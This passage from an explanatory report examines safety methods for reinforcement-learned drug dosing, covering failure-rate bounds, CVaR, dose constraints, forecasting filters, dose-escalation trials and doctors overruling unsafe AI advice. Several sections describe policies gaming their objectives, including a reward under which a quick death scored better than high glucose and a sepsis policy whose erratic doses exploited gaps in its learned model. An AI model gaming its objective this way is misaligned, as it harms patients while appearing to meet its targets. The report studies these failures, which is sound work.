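### Failures too rare to appear

A policy can also pass because its fatal mistakes are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, which is approximately

p = 3/n

After 450 clean runs, like those before the first failures in Fox and colleagues' insulin experiment, the rate of catastrophic failure could still be as high as 0.67% per run. Each run lasted ten days, so a patient who used such a pump for a year would go through 36.5 such periods and, at that rate, have a 22% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs, or 82 years of simulated treatment. For a sepsis policy with 25 matching records and no deaths, by the same calculation, the death rate could be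 as high as about 12%.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs on the same virtual patient are not. Emerson and colleagues tested each offline method 270 times without a failure, but on only 30 virtual patients. If failures happen by chance in any run, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.1%. But if the policy fails only in patients with some unusual trait, the limit depends on the number of patients, and up to about 10% of patients could have that trait. Testing the same 30 patients again would not reduce this figure.

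### What an average leaves out

Even when a test does include deaths, an average return can hide them. The table compares two invented policies over 1,000 runs each.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 2 |
| Return if the patient survives | −400 | −350 |
| Return if the patient dies | – | −10,000 |
| Average return | −400 | −369 |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | −400 | −2,280 |

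Policy B has the better average because a small gain in 998 runs outweighs two deaths. The last row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance. To calculate it, researchers sort the returns from worst to best and average only the worst share α:

CVaR = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k) / k, where k = α · n

Here α is 1% and n is 1,000, so k is 10. Policy A ranks higher for any α below about 39%. Reporting only the return of the tenth-worst run would not work, because for Policy B that return is a respectable −350.

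Summaries across training runs can also hide dangerous policies. Frost and colleagues averaged the middle half of their 50 training runs, a standard way to stop a few odd results from distorting a comparison between methods. But a dozen of the 50 policies could be lethal and all fall in the worst-scoring quarter, which this average discards. A count of deaths over all runs is easier to interpret than CVaR, but CVaR adds information about severe harm short of death, such as hours of very low glucose in a few patients.

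CVaR still depends on the reward function. Under the flawed insulin reward, a quick death scored better than staying at 250 mg/dL, so the worst 1% of runs might contain no deaths. Estimating CVaR also takes far more data than estimating an average. With 25 matching records, the worst 1% is a quarter of one patient, so CVaR at the 1% level is practical only in a simulator.

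## Dose limits and safety constraints

Better rewards and better data lower the score of a harmful dose, but the program can still give it. Designers can also restrict the policy directly. Papers use the phrase "safety constraint" for several different restrictions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of a high cost, and limits that must hold at every step. With ordinary penalties included, an insulin pump could have four kinds of safeguard:

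| Safeguard | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Subtract 100 points for each reading below 54 mg/dL | No limit on harm, because the program accepts a low reading if that gains it more than 100 points elsewhere |
| Limit on expected harm | An average of at most 15 minutes a week below 54 mg/dL | The average across patients, if training succeeds and the patients resemble those in training |
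| Limit on the probability of harm | At most a 0.1% chance of spending over two hours of a week below 54 mg/dL | How often this harm occurs, under the same conditions |
| Hard block | Never more than 2 units at once | The size of every dose, but not its effect |

Suppose two policies both leave patients below 54 mg/dL for an average of 15 minutes a week. Under the first, every patient spends 15 minutes below that level. Under the second, 99% of patients spend no time below it and 1% spend 25 hours, which could kill them. Both policies satisfy the limit on expected harm, but the second exceeds the limit on probability tenfold.

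*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes stricter constraints, which require the total cost to stay under its limit in every run, or every step to be safe, even during training. Nobody can predict a patient's response to a dose with certainty, so a program can guarantee that the doses it gives meet these constraints, but not that the resulting glucose levels will.

### Learning under an expected limit

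The usual mathematical form of an expected limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps a cost C separate from the reward R and looks for the policy that achieves

maximum E[Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where d is the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this form to the cost having the same structure as the return, so a program can estimate both in the same way.

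Many programs solve the problem with a Lagrangian, which combines the two quantities into one:

L = J_R − λ · (J_C − d)

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost, and λ is a price on cost that can't go below zero. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

Suppose the limit is 2 low readings a day, the current policy averages 5, the penalty λ for each low reading is 1 point, and the step size η is 0.1. The penalty rises by 0.3, so each low reading now subtracts 1.3 points. If the average later falls to 1, the penalty drops by 0.1. The designer states the acceptable amount of harm and training finds the penalty, which the designer would otherwise have to guess. However, the policy can exceed the limit many times before training finds the right penalty.

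### Deaths within the limit

Let the cost be 1 if a patient dies during a year of treatment and 0 otherwise. A policy that causes one death per 1,000 patient-years has an expected cost of 0.001, so it satisfies a limit of 0.001. If 100,000 people used the pump, about 100 would die each year and the policy would still satisfy its constraint.

Limiting the probability of death to 0.1% a year would permit the same number of deaths as limiting the average to one per 1,000 patients a year, because a patient can die only once. Limits on the probability of a harm and limits on its average amount differ only for harms that vary in length or severity.

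Discounting can make the limit much looser than it looks. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a death 24 hours after the start adds only 0.055 to the discounted cost. A policy that killed 1.8% of its patients at that point would still satisfy the limit of 0.001. A designer can avoid this by not discounting the cost of death.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can also serve as a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability of any unsafe step. If runs average at most 0.01 unsafe steps, then at most 1% of runs can contain one, because each such run adds at least one unsafe step to the total. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a limit built this way works exactly without discounting and approximately when γ is close to 1. But the substitute limit rejects some acceptable policies. If 0.5% of runs include an hour of low glucose, or 12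 unsafe steps, the policy meets the 1% limit on probability, but its average of 0.06 unsafe steps per run is six times the substitute limit.

### Caps on single doses and on active insulin

A cap on each dose is easy to program and check, but it doesn't limit the total. A pump that may give 2 units of insulin every five minutes can give 24 units in an hour. For an adult who normally uses 47 units a day, that is about half a day's insulin. By the simulator's rule of thumb, it is enough to lower glucose by about 870 mg/dL, which would be lethal unless the patient received a great deal of sugar.

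Basu and colleagues capped adult doses at 2.5 units, but their program could choose a dose every nine minutes, which still allows almost 17 units an hour. They intended the program to combine small doses, especially around meals. Their reward also subtracts 0.1 times the square of each dose, so splitting a dose lowers the total penalty. Before the reward is rescaled, the penalty is 0.625 points for one dose of 2.5 units and 0.125 points in total for five doses of 0.5 units. Smaller doses give the program more chances to stop, but nine minutes is too short to observe the effect of the last dose.

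A better limit counts the insulin that earlier doses have left in the body. The formula in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* is

active insulin at time t = Σ b_k · K(t − k)

where b_k is the dose given at time k, and K is the fraction of a dose still active after the time that has passed. K starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the insulin wears off.

Suppose K, the fraction of a dose still active, falls in a straight line to zero over four hours, and active insulin is capped at 5 units. A program requests 2 units every five minutes. The pump gives the first two doses in full. By the third request, 3.9 units are still active, so it gives only 1.1. After that, it can replace only the roughly 0.1 units that wear off between requests. It delivers about 6 units in the first hour instead of the 24 requested.

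The cap still has to suit the patient. By the rule of thumb, 5 active units can lower glucose by about 87 mg/dL in the least sensitive virtual adult and about 405 mg/dL in the most sensitive. The same 5 units are also safer just after a large meal than at bedtime. Using a single decay curve for everyone ignores differences in how quickly people absorb insulin. The testbed's formula also leaves out background insulin, which is reasonable there because the background rate is fixed. In a pump whose program controls the background rate, the same formula would miss much of the insulin that the program gives.

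### A filter that forecasts glucose

A safety filter checks each dose after the program has chosen it and before the pump delivers it. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, built one into a controller called TSODE, which works as follows:

1. Every three minutes, the controller collects the last half hour of glucose readings, along with active insulin, carbohydrates, the time of day and measures of risk.
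2. It chooses a dose from 0 to 3 units, in steps of 0.2. During a warm-up period it uses Thompson sampling, and afterwards it takes the dose with the best average reward for the current glucose level and trend. It adds insulin if a meal is due.
3. A neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes, assuming that the pump gives this dose. The network has learned how fast the patient's condition changes, and the program adds up those changes over time. This is the "neural differential equation".
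4. The filter applies two tests. A weighted average of the forecast, in which the nearest readings count most, must stay above a threshold, and glucose must not fall faster than a set rate. The filter allows a margin for error based on the forecaster's past mistakes.
5. If the dose fails either test, the filter searches between zero and the proposed dose for the largest one that passes. If none passes, it gives nothing.
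6. Fixed rules then check the glucose level, its trend and the active insulin, and apply a further cap late at night.

In an invented example, a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL and the program proposes 2 units of insulin. The forecast for 30 minutes ahead is 101 mg/dL. Past forecasts have rarely been more than 6 mg/dL too high, so the filter uses a cautious forecast of 95. The filter rejects the dose because glucose would fall by 0.83 mg/dL a minute, which is above the limit of 0.75. With 1 unit, the cautious forecast is 100 and the dose passes. The filter then searches between 1 and 2 units and settles on 1.5, which gives a cautious forecast of 97.5 and a fall right at the limit.

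This dose is still too large for a patient who is not about to eat. By the rule of thumb, 1.5 units eventually lower the glucose of an adult on 47 units a day by 54 mg/dL, to 66. Most of that fall comes after the 30-minute forecast ends, so the filter depends heavily on its cap on active insulin to prevent delayed lows. The filter also skips the forecast tests when glucose is high and rising, which is when a program is most likely to give another correction before the last one has finished acting.

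TSODE was tested on virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, with 30 days of warm-up and 14 days of evaluation. The table gives averages for the evaluation period.

| Controller | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mealtime formula | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Conventional controller | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Thompson sampling with a conventional forecast | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% |

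TSODE did best on time in range, but its patients still spent more than two hours a day in hypoglycaemia, over twice the recommended limit. The conventional controller was also a weak baseline. When Fox and colleagues tuned one for each patient, glucose was below 70 mg/dL only 2% of the time, although their patients and meals were different. Liu and colleagues didn't test TSODE without its filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The results also exclude the warm-up period, when the program was still exploring.

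### Safety learned on one patient

A program that learns to meet safety constraints in training may violate them when treating other patients. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested this with eight constrained learning algorithms, three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups. For each combination, a program trained on one virtual patient in one-day episodes for 5 million steps, then treated nine others for seven days each without further training. It recommended mealtime insulin and food, and the simulated patients always followed its advice.

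Seven of the eight algorithms met the study's safety standard on the training patient, keeping glucose in range more than 80% of the time and scoring below 5 on a risk index that rises with both high and low glucose. None of the seven met it on the new patients, where time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, a loss of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on the training patient, so a constrained method can fail even on the patient it was trained on.

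Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a program trained on many patients might lose less. But the result shows that satisfying a limit in training is weak evidence that a program will satisfy it for patients with a different physiology, even when they are the same age and have the same type of diabetes.

The study then added a filter that forecasts glucose two hours ahead, which covers much more of a dose's effect than TSODE's 30 minutes. The filter penalizes any dose predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high. In type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. In type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, the largest gain was 14 percentage points.

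The filter makes dangerous doses less likely, although the paper describes it as blocking them. A hard block would reduce an unsafe dose's probability to zero. The filter instead subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of that probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the policy would give an unsafe dose 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, subtracting 5 reduces the unsafe choice to about 6%, and subtracting 15 reduces it to about 3 in a million. If the policy would choose the unsafe dose 99.9% of the time, subtracting 5 reduces it only to 87%.

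A proof shows that if the forecast is rarely more than 10 mg/dL too high at any point in the two hours, a dose that passes the filter's 80 mg/dL test will rarely take glucose below 70. On unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, however, the average forecasting error was about 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. These averages include underestimates, and only overestimates can make the filter miss a coming low, but the 10 mg/dL margin is still clearly too small for the children.

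These figures support the objection that forecasts fail on unusual patients. Because the filter still helped on average, the objection justifies checking forecasts separately for each patient and keeping simpler limits as a backup, but not abandoning forecasts. According to the study, unannounced meals and acute stress could also make the forecasts wrong for any patient.

### Evidence before a policy changes

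Another approach is to keep the current treatment until the data show that a new policy is safe. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, called algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Such an algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a is the learning algorithm and a(D) is the policy it returns. In their insulin experiment, g is the increase in hypoglycaemia compared with the current policy, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of returning a policy that increases it.

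The algorithm typically uses part of the data to choose a new policy and the rest to test it. Suppose the new policy appears to reduce low glucose by 3 minutes a day over 100 days of test data, and the daily estimates have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The upper 95% limit on the change is then an increase of 0.3 minutes, so the policy fails. With the same average over 400 days, the upper limit is a reduction of about 1.4 minutes, so the policy passes. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the patient's treatment doesn't change.

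Thomas and colleagues compared the Seldonian algorithm with a standard algorithm in 200 trials on a diabetes simulator. The standard algorithm often returned policies that increased hypoglycaemia, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycaemia. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve treatment with three to six months of data. No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

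A worked example in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* shows how much data the method can need. The policy sets two numbers in a standard formula for mealtime insulin:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

A doctor first proposes a range for each number used to calculate the insulin dose, and the algorithm searches for a smaller range that works better. One of these numbers is CR, the grams of carbohydrate covered by one unit of insulin. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR range of 5 to 15 allows doses from 4 to 12 units. The algorithm can use a new range only if there is 95% confidence that it won't make hypoglycaemia worse.

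The method with the safety test began to find acceptable ranges with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to find one every time. In 100 trials at each amount of data, it never returned a range that broke the constraint, while the same method without the safety test did so even with 100 days of data. The experiment used one virtual adult, chosen for relatively stable glucose, and measured the starting level of hypoglycaemia over 5,000 simulated days, which no clinic could do for a real patient.

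The guarantee compares the new policy with the old one, so it doesn't make treatment safe if the old policy was dangerous. One combination within the doctor's range sent the virtual patient's glucose below 36 mg/dL. The 95% confidence also applies only to average hypoglycaemia, so a policy could meet the guarantee and still cause a rare fatal low. A designer could measure harm by deaths instead, but would then need far more data.

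The method also relies on past data to estimate what a new policy would do. In the Toolkit example, the program chose its settings at random within a known range, so the importance weights were reliable. But in hospital records, unrecorded reasons for a dose could make the statistical test give a wrong result with high confidence.

### Limits for a sepsis policy

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combined limits on harm with a limit on unfamiliar treatment. They used records from 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis to model how patients respond to fluids and vasopressors, then trained a policy inside the model. To limit harm, they constrained how often blood oxygen fell below 92% and how often urine output fell below 0.5 mL per kg per hour.

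A third constraint used a "guardian", a classifier that flags combinations of patient condition and dose unlike those in the records. The policy had to keep the expected number of flagged combinations below a limit. Unlike conservative Q-learning, the guardian flags unfamiliar patient conditions as well as unfamiliar doses.

Without the guardian, the policy almost never agreed with the clinicians, even though it still had its constraints on oxygen and urine. Its vasopressor doses changed about 12 times as much between steps as theirs, and its fluid doses about 76 times as much. These erratic doses reduced the number of unsafe readings in the learned model because the model had no data on their real effects. With the guardian, the policy agreed with clinicians 55% of the time and changed doses about as smoothly as they did. A limit on predicted harm therefore gives little protection if the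 policy can reach conditions where the predictions are meaningless.

Yan and colleagues estimate that the guarded policy would cut mortality by 78%, from 6.3% to 1.4%. No patient received the policy's doses, and the estimate comes from the same kind of retrospective data that produced implausibly large benefits for the AI Clinician. They also prove that a guarded policy is likely to stay within familiar treatment, but the proof doesn't cover the classifier in their experiment, an approximation that was easier to compute.

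A guardian trained on the Boston records could also accept untreated low blood pressure as normal, because clinicians there often tolerated it.

### Who chooses the limits

A common objection is that constraints only move the problem of specifying good treatment from the reward to the limits. The designers of the sepsis policy, for example, set limits on low oxygen and low urine output but not on low blood pressure, which vasopressors treat. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't prevent harms the user never considered.

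Constraints can make safety requirements easier to specify. A doctor may be able to say that a patient should spend no more than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL without knowing how heavily to penalize a low reading compared with a high one. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* describes an even simpler method, in which a medical researcher marks the past glucose traces that contain a dangerous low. The researcher doesn't have to know which pump settings caused it.

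Choosing the 1% is still a value judgement, but doctors, patients and regulators can question a stated limit more easily than a number buried in a reward function, and it is easier to check afterwards. So the objection holds for harms the designers forgot, but is weaker for those they considered.

### Harm from withholding insulin

Strict limits on insulin prevent low blood glucose but can cause dangerous highs. In the TSODE experiment, the fixed mealtime formula was the safest controller if judged only by lows, because it never let glucose fall below 70 mg/dL. However, average glucose was 212 mg/dL, and patients were in range only 15% of the time.

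The diabetes testbed measured the trade-off by adding a fixed-rule filter. When glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the rules blocked insulin and forced the patient to eat. They also blocked insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, and forced a correction dose when glucose was above 250 and less than 2 units of insulin were active. The table compares this filter with the forecasting filter for two algorithms in type 1 diabetes. PPO-Lag uses the Lagrangian method, and CPO restricts each training update to changes that should keep the expected cost within its limit.

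| Algorithm and filter | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, no filter | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecast | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |
| CPO, no filter | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecast | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |

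The fixed rules prevented the most low-glucose events, but high-glucose events rose sharply and the overall risk index got worse. This happened partly because the rules blocked insulin and partly because they set off a cycle in which a forced insulin correction pushed glucose too low, the rescue food pushed it too high, and the next correction began the cycle again. These results are stronger evidence against this set of rules than against fixed rules in general. A simple cap on active insulin, for example, does not force anyone to take food or insulin.

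The forecasting filter avoided most of the trade-off, but only when its forecasts were accurate enough on average. To allow for even the average forecast error in children with type 1 diabetes, the filter's lower threshold would have to rise from 80 to 100 mg/dL. The filter would then discourage any dose predicted to bring a child's glucose to 90 mg/dL, which is a healthy level.

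## Trying learned dosing policies on real patients

Even if a dosing policy does well in a simulator and on past records, some patient eventually has to be the first to receive its doses. New drugs present the same problem, and medicine has long-standing rules for handling it.

### How medicine permits experiments

The first rule is that people must agree to join a trial after hearing what will happen and what could go wrong. Someone with diabetes can consent days before the first dose. A patient in septic shock is often confused or unconscious, so a relative or another representative usually has to decide.

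A trial that compares treatments also needs equipoise, which is uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty has to exist in the medical community as a whole, so a doctor who suspects one treatment is better can still take part. Equipoise rules out much unrestricted exploration. For example, experts agree that 2.5 units of insulin would be wrong for a person whose glucose is 75 mg/dL and who isn't about to eat. But they disagree about how much fluid to give many patients with sepsis, so a trial comparing two moderate amounts could meet this requirement.

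Stopping rules end a trial early if the results are bad. Suppose a trial of an insulin policy will stop if at least two of the first ten patients have severe hypoglycaemia. If the policy causes it in 20% of patients, the rule stops the trial 62% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, which is still far too high, the rule stops it only 9% of the time. Small trials can therefore catch a very dangerous policy but will usually miss a moderately dangerous one.

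### One step of a dose-escalation trial

Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a drug in people. Doctors start with a low dose and raise it in steps to find the highest dose with acceptable side effects. In the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, a statistical model uses the results so far to choose the next dose. As in reinforcement learning, the model learns from the results of the doses it chose.

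In this invented example, doctors are testing four doses of a cancer drug. They want the dose that causes severe side effects in about 25% of patients, a rate that cancer trials often accept because the disease itself is so dangerous. They expect the four doses to carry risks of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%, but they could be wrong, so the model sets the true risk at

risk = pᵃ

where p is the expected risk and a is unknown. To keep the arithmetic short, a can be only ½, 1 or 2, and each is equally likely at the start.

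| Dose | Risk if the drug is more toxic than expected (a = ½) | Risk if it is as expected (a = 1) | Risk if it is less toxic (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 22% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 20 mg | 35% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 30 mg | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 40 mg | 63% | 40% | 16% |

Three patients take 20 mg, and one has a severe side effect. If q is the risk at 20 mg, the probability of this result is 3q(1 − q)², which is 44% in the first case, 28% in the second and 4% in the third. Dividing each figure by their total gives the new probabilities of the three cases: 58%, 36.5% and 5.5%. Averaging each row of the table with these weights gives a risk of 15% at 10 mg, 25% at 20 mg and 38% at 30 mg. Based on the average risk alone, the next patient should get 20 mg again.

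An overdose limit, like the one Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998, adds a second test. Suppose the trial rejects any dose with more than a 25% chance that its true risk is above one third. At 20 mg that chance is 58%, so the next patient gets 10 mg. If none of the three patients had suffered a severe side effect, the same calculation would have allowed 30 mg, with an estimated risk of 19% and a 15% chance that the true risk was above one third.

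A program using upper confidence bounds would first try every dose once, so one of the first four patients would get 40 mg. Its bonus for uncertainty would then favour the least-tested doses, whereas the overdose limit counts uncertainty against a dose. A program using ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 would give 40 mg to at least 2.5% of patients, whatever had happened at the lower doses.

The trial's model also links the doses, so one side effect at 20 mg raises the estimated risk at 30 and 40 mg before anyone has taken those doses. A Q-learning table stores a separate number for each dose, so a bad result at 20 mg doesn't change its estimate for 40 mg. The link depends on harm rising with the dose, which is true of most side effects but only partly true of insulin, since too little is also harmful. Doctors also typically wait weeks for side effects before raising the dose, while an insulin pump sets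 its next dose after five minutes.

Even a careful search for the highest tolerable dose can end at a dose higher than patients need. UVA Research News' *Department of Public Health Sciences Researchers Secure $2M NIH Grant* (2026) explains that the traditional method assumes a larger dose works better, which is untrue of many newer cancer drugs. As the dose of these drugs rises, their benefit levels off or falls while the side effects keep increasing. Mark Conaway and Gina Petroni of the University of Virginia are designing trials that look for more than one safe and effective dose.

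### Trials on people up to late 2026

Published trials of reinforcement-learned dosing in people are few and small. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) used a learned policy to sedate healthy volunteers. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used one to recommend insulin doses for hospital patients. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial of a machine-learning system from the same Shanghai hospital as the 2023 study. The paper doesn't describe that system as reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about learned dosing policies.

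| Study | People | Learning during the trial | Who could overrule the program | Harms recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 15 volunteers | None | The anaesthetist | No injury reported, but no full list of adverse events |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 patients | None described | A doctor, who confirmed doses twice a day | No severe hypoglycaemia |
| Ying and colleagues | 149 patients, 75 of them on the system | None described | A doctor, on the morning round | No severe hypoglycaemia in either group, one bruise from a glucose sensor |

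At least one study has let a dosing program keep learning from patients during treatment. In 2024, Jafar and colleagues reported a 16-week feasibility study, with no control group, of 15 adults with type 1 diabetes. Their program used each person's glucose results to adjust insulin for high-fat meals and for meals followed by exercise. Such meals come at most a few times a day, which leaves time to see the effect of one dose before choosing the next.

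### The anaesthesia study

Propofol makes people unconscious within minutes, but too much depresses breathing and lowers blood pressure. Moore and colleagues built a controller that relied on the bispectral index, a score calculated from the brain's electrical activity that runs from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake). Every five seconds the controller chose one of 15 infusion rates, and its reward was minus the distance between the score and a target. The reward did not include breathing or blood pressure, so the clinicians had to watch those themselves. As with insulin, the controller could add the drug but not remove it, and the effect could lag by more than two minutes.

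All the exploration took place in a simulator. The program used a form of Q-learning and trained on 50 million simulated sessions of 5,000 seconds each, or about 7,900 years of anaesthesia. This took roughly a week on a desktop computer. Moore and colleagues then tested the policy on 1,000 varied virtual patients and kept it fixed for the volunteers. They had considered a policy that kept learning, but preferred a fixed one when seeking ethics approval and expected it to face lighter regulation later.

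The controller held each volunteer at two depths of sedation, with target scores of 40 and 60. At each depth, the researchers applied a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery. According to the paper's summary, scores were within 5 points of the target for a median of 85.5% of the time. But the results the paper lists for each volunteer have a median of 76.1%, below the researchers' goal of 80%.

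Few of the problems came from the learned doses. One volunteer had a cold and coughed heavily, and someone cut one session short by setting up the pump wrongly after changing a syringe. A more revealing problem was that the controller could not tell ordinary sleep from sedation. When the target rose from 40 to 60, it correctly stopped the drug, but the score stayed low in five of eight volunteers. They had apparently fallen asleep, which also lowers the score, and a clinician had to wake them. Moore and colleagues also warn that the controller could not reliably handle a long loss of the brain signal.

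The volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 26, so the study provides little evidence about elderly or critically ill patients, who are most at risk from a wrong propofol dose. More than a decade later, *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three anaesthetic controllers trained with reinforcement learning from 2023 to 2025, all tested in simulation.

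### Insulin for hospital patients

Wang and colleagues used the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They trained a network to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin, then trained a policy by letting it try doses on that model. A second training term pulled the policy towards the doses doctors had given.

The reward function offers little protection against severely low glucose. As printed, the formula has a misplaced bracket and would give every reading a score of −1. With the bracket in its usual place, the score is −1 for any reading below 70 mg/dL or above about 219, so a glucose of 30 is penalised no more than a glucose of 220. Protection against severe lows had to come from steering the policy towards doctors' doses and from the doctors' own checks.

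The team evaluated the policy in two stages before the trial. Experts first compared its doses for 40 past patients with those of 15 doctors, and rated them above the junior and mid-level doctors' doses and slightly below the senior doctors'. Endocrinologists then judged 40 recommendations for 20 current patients. The trial lasted up to five days per patient.

Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL between the first and last day of treatment. Time in range rose from 61% to 86%, and time below 70 mg/dL stayed just above 1%. But the trial had no control group, and patients on a specialist ward with standard meals might have improved anyway. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, so the trial tested the policy and the doctors together, and the effects of the rejected doses are unknown. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients, that result is consistent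 with a true rate of up to 17% over the few days of treatment.

In a controlled trial at three Chinese hospitals, Ying and colleagues randomly assigned patients with type 2 diabetes to five days of doses chosen by the system or by senior endocrinologists. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the system to 8 points better, which met the limit of 6 points worse that the researchers had set beforehand. Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, but the adoption rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all of the advice was good or the doctors had largely stopped questioning it.

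*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, including this one. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, though one trial had only six participants. The systems included adaptive dose calculators, a conversational assistant and neural networks that control pumps, but the review doesn't list reinforcement learning among the methods.

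### Policies approaching the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers have moved towards live use in steps. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units, meant to confirm that the software works reliably. According to Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2*, the earlier stage showed the system's output only to off-duty clinicians, and the next stage was to run it in real time beside actual patients in four units. The listing describes a plan, so it isn't evidence that the advice is safe.

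Other projects are further from treating patients. GLUCOSE, an insulin policy described in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, learned from the records of 5,228 patients. Its developers tested it on other records and compared it with clinicians. For Parkinson's disease, *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026) reports that most work on dosing algorithms has used past data or simulation, and proposes a doctor-supervised trial as the next step.

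### How doctors respond to unsafe advice

In most of these trials, the main safeguard was a doctor who could refuse a dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a computer's advice. The doctors then said whether they would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out.

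The researchers had invented all the advice. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors believed the advice came from a real system that had done well on past data but had never been tried on patients.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who didn't stop it but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. That is a loose definition of rejection, since doctors had asked for such help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice. At the 83% rate, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

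Doctors also changed their own vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A shift of 0.08 is as large as the full range of the AI Clinician's second dose level. The doctors most influenced by the advice tended to be those who asked for help, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of these doses. In a further test, the nurse tried to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors who had stopped the dose then let it through.

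Explanations didn't noticeably help. The screen offered four kinds:

- how much better the program rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the risk of death
- the measurements that had mattered most
- the past cases that had most influenced training

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. Festor and colleagues didn't compare these doctors with a group who saw no explanations, so the study can't rule out that the explanations helped somewhat. But if a policy recommends a dose because it overestimates the dose's value, an explanation based on the same estimate will make the dose look well justified.

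Unsafe advice would probably be harder to catch on real wards. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme enough for most specialists to recognise. A third of the advice was unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay alert. If only 1% of a system's advice were unsafe and doctors stopped advice at the same rates, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones out of every 1,000. Doctors who are nearly always wrong to object may object less often, which would let more unsafe doses through.

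### When the policy disagrees with doctors

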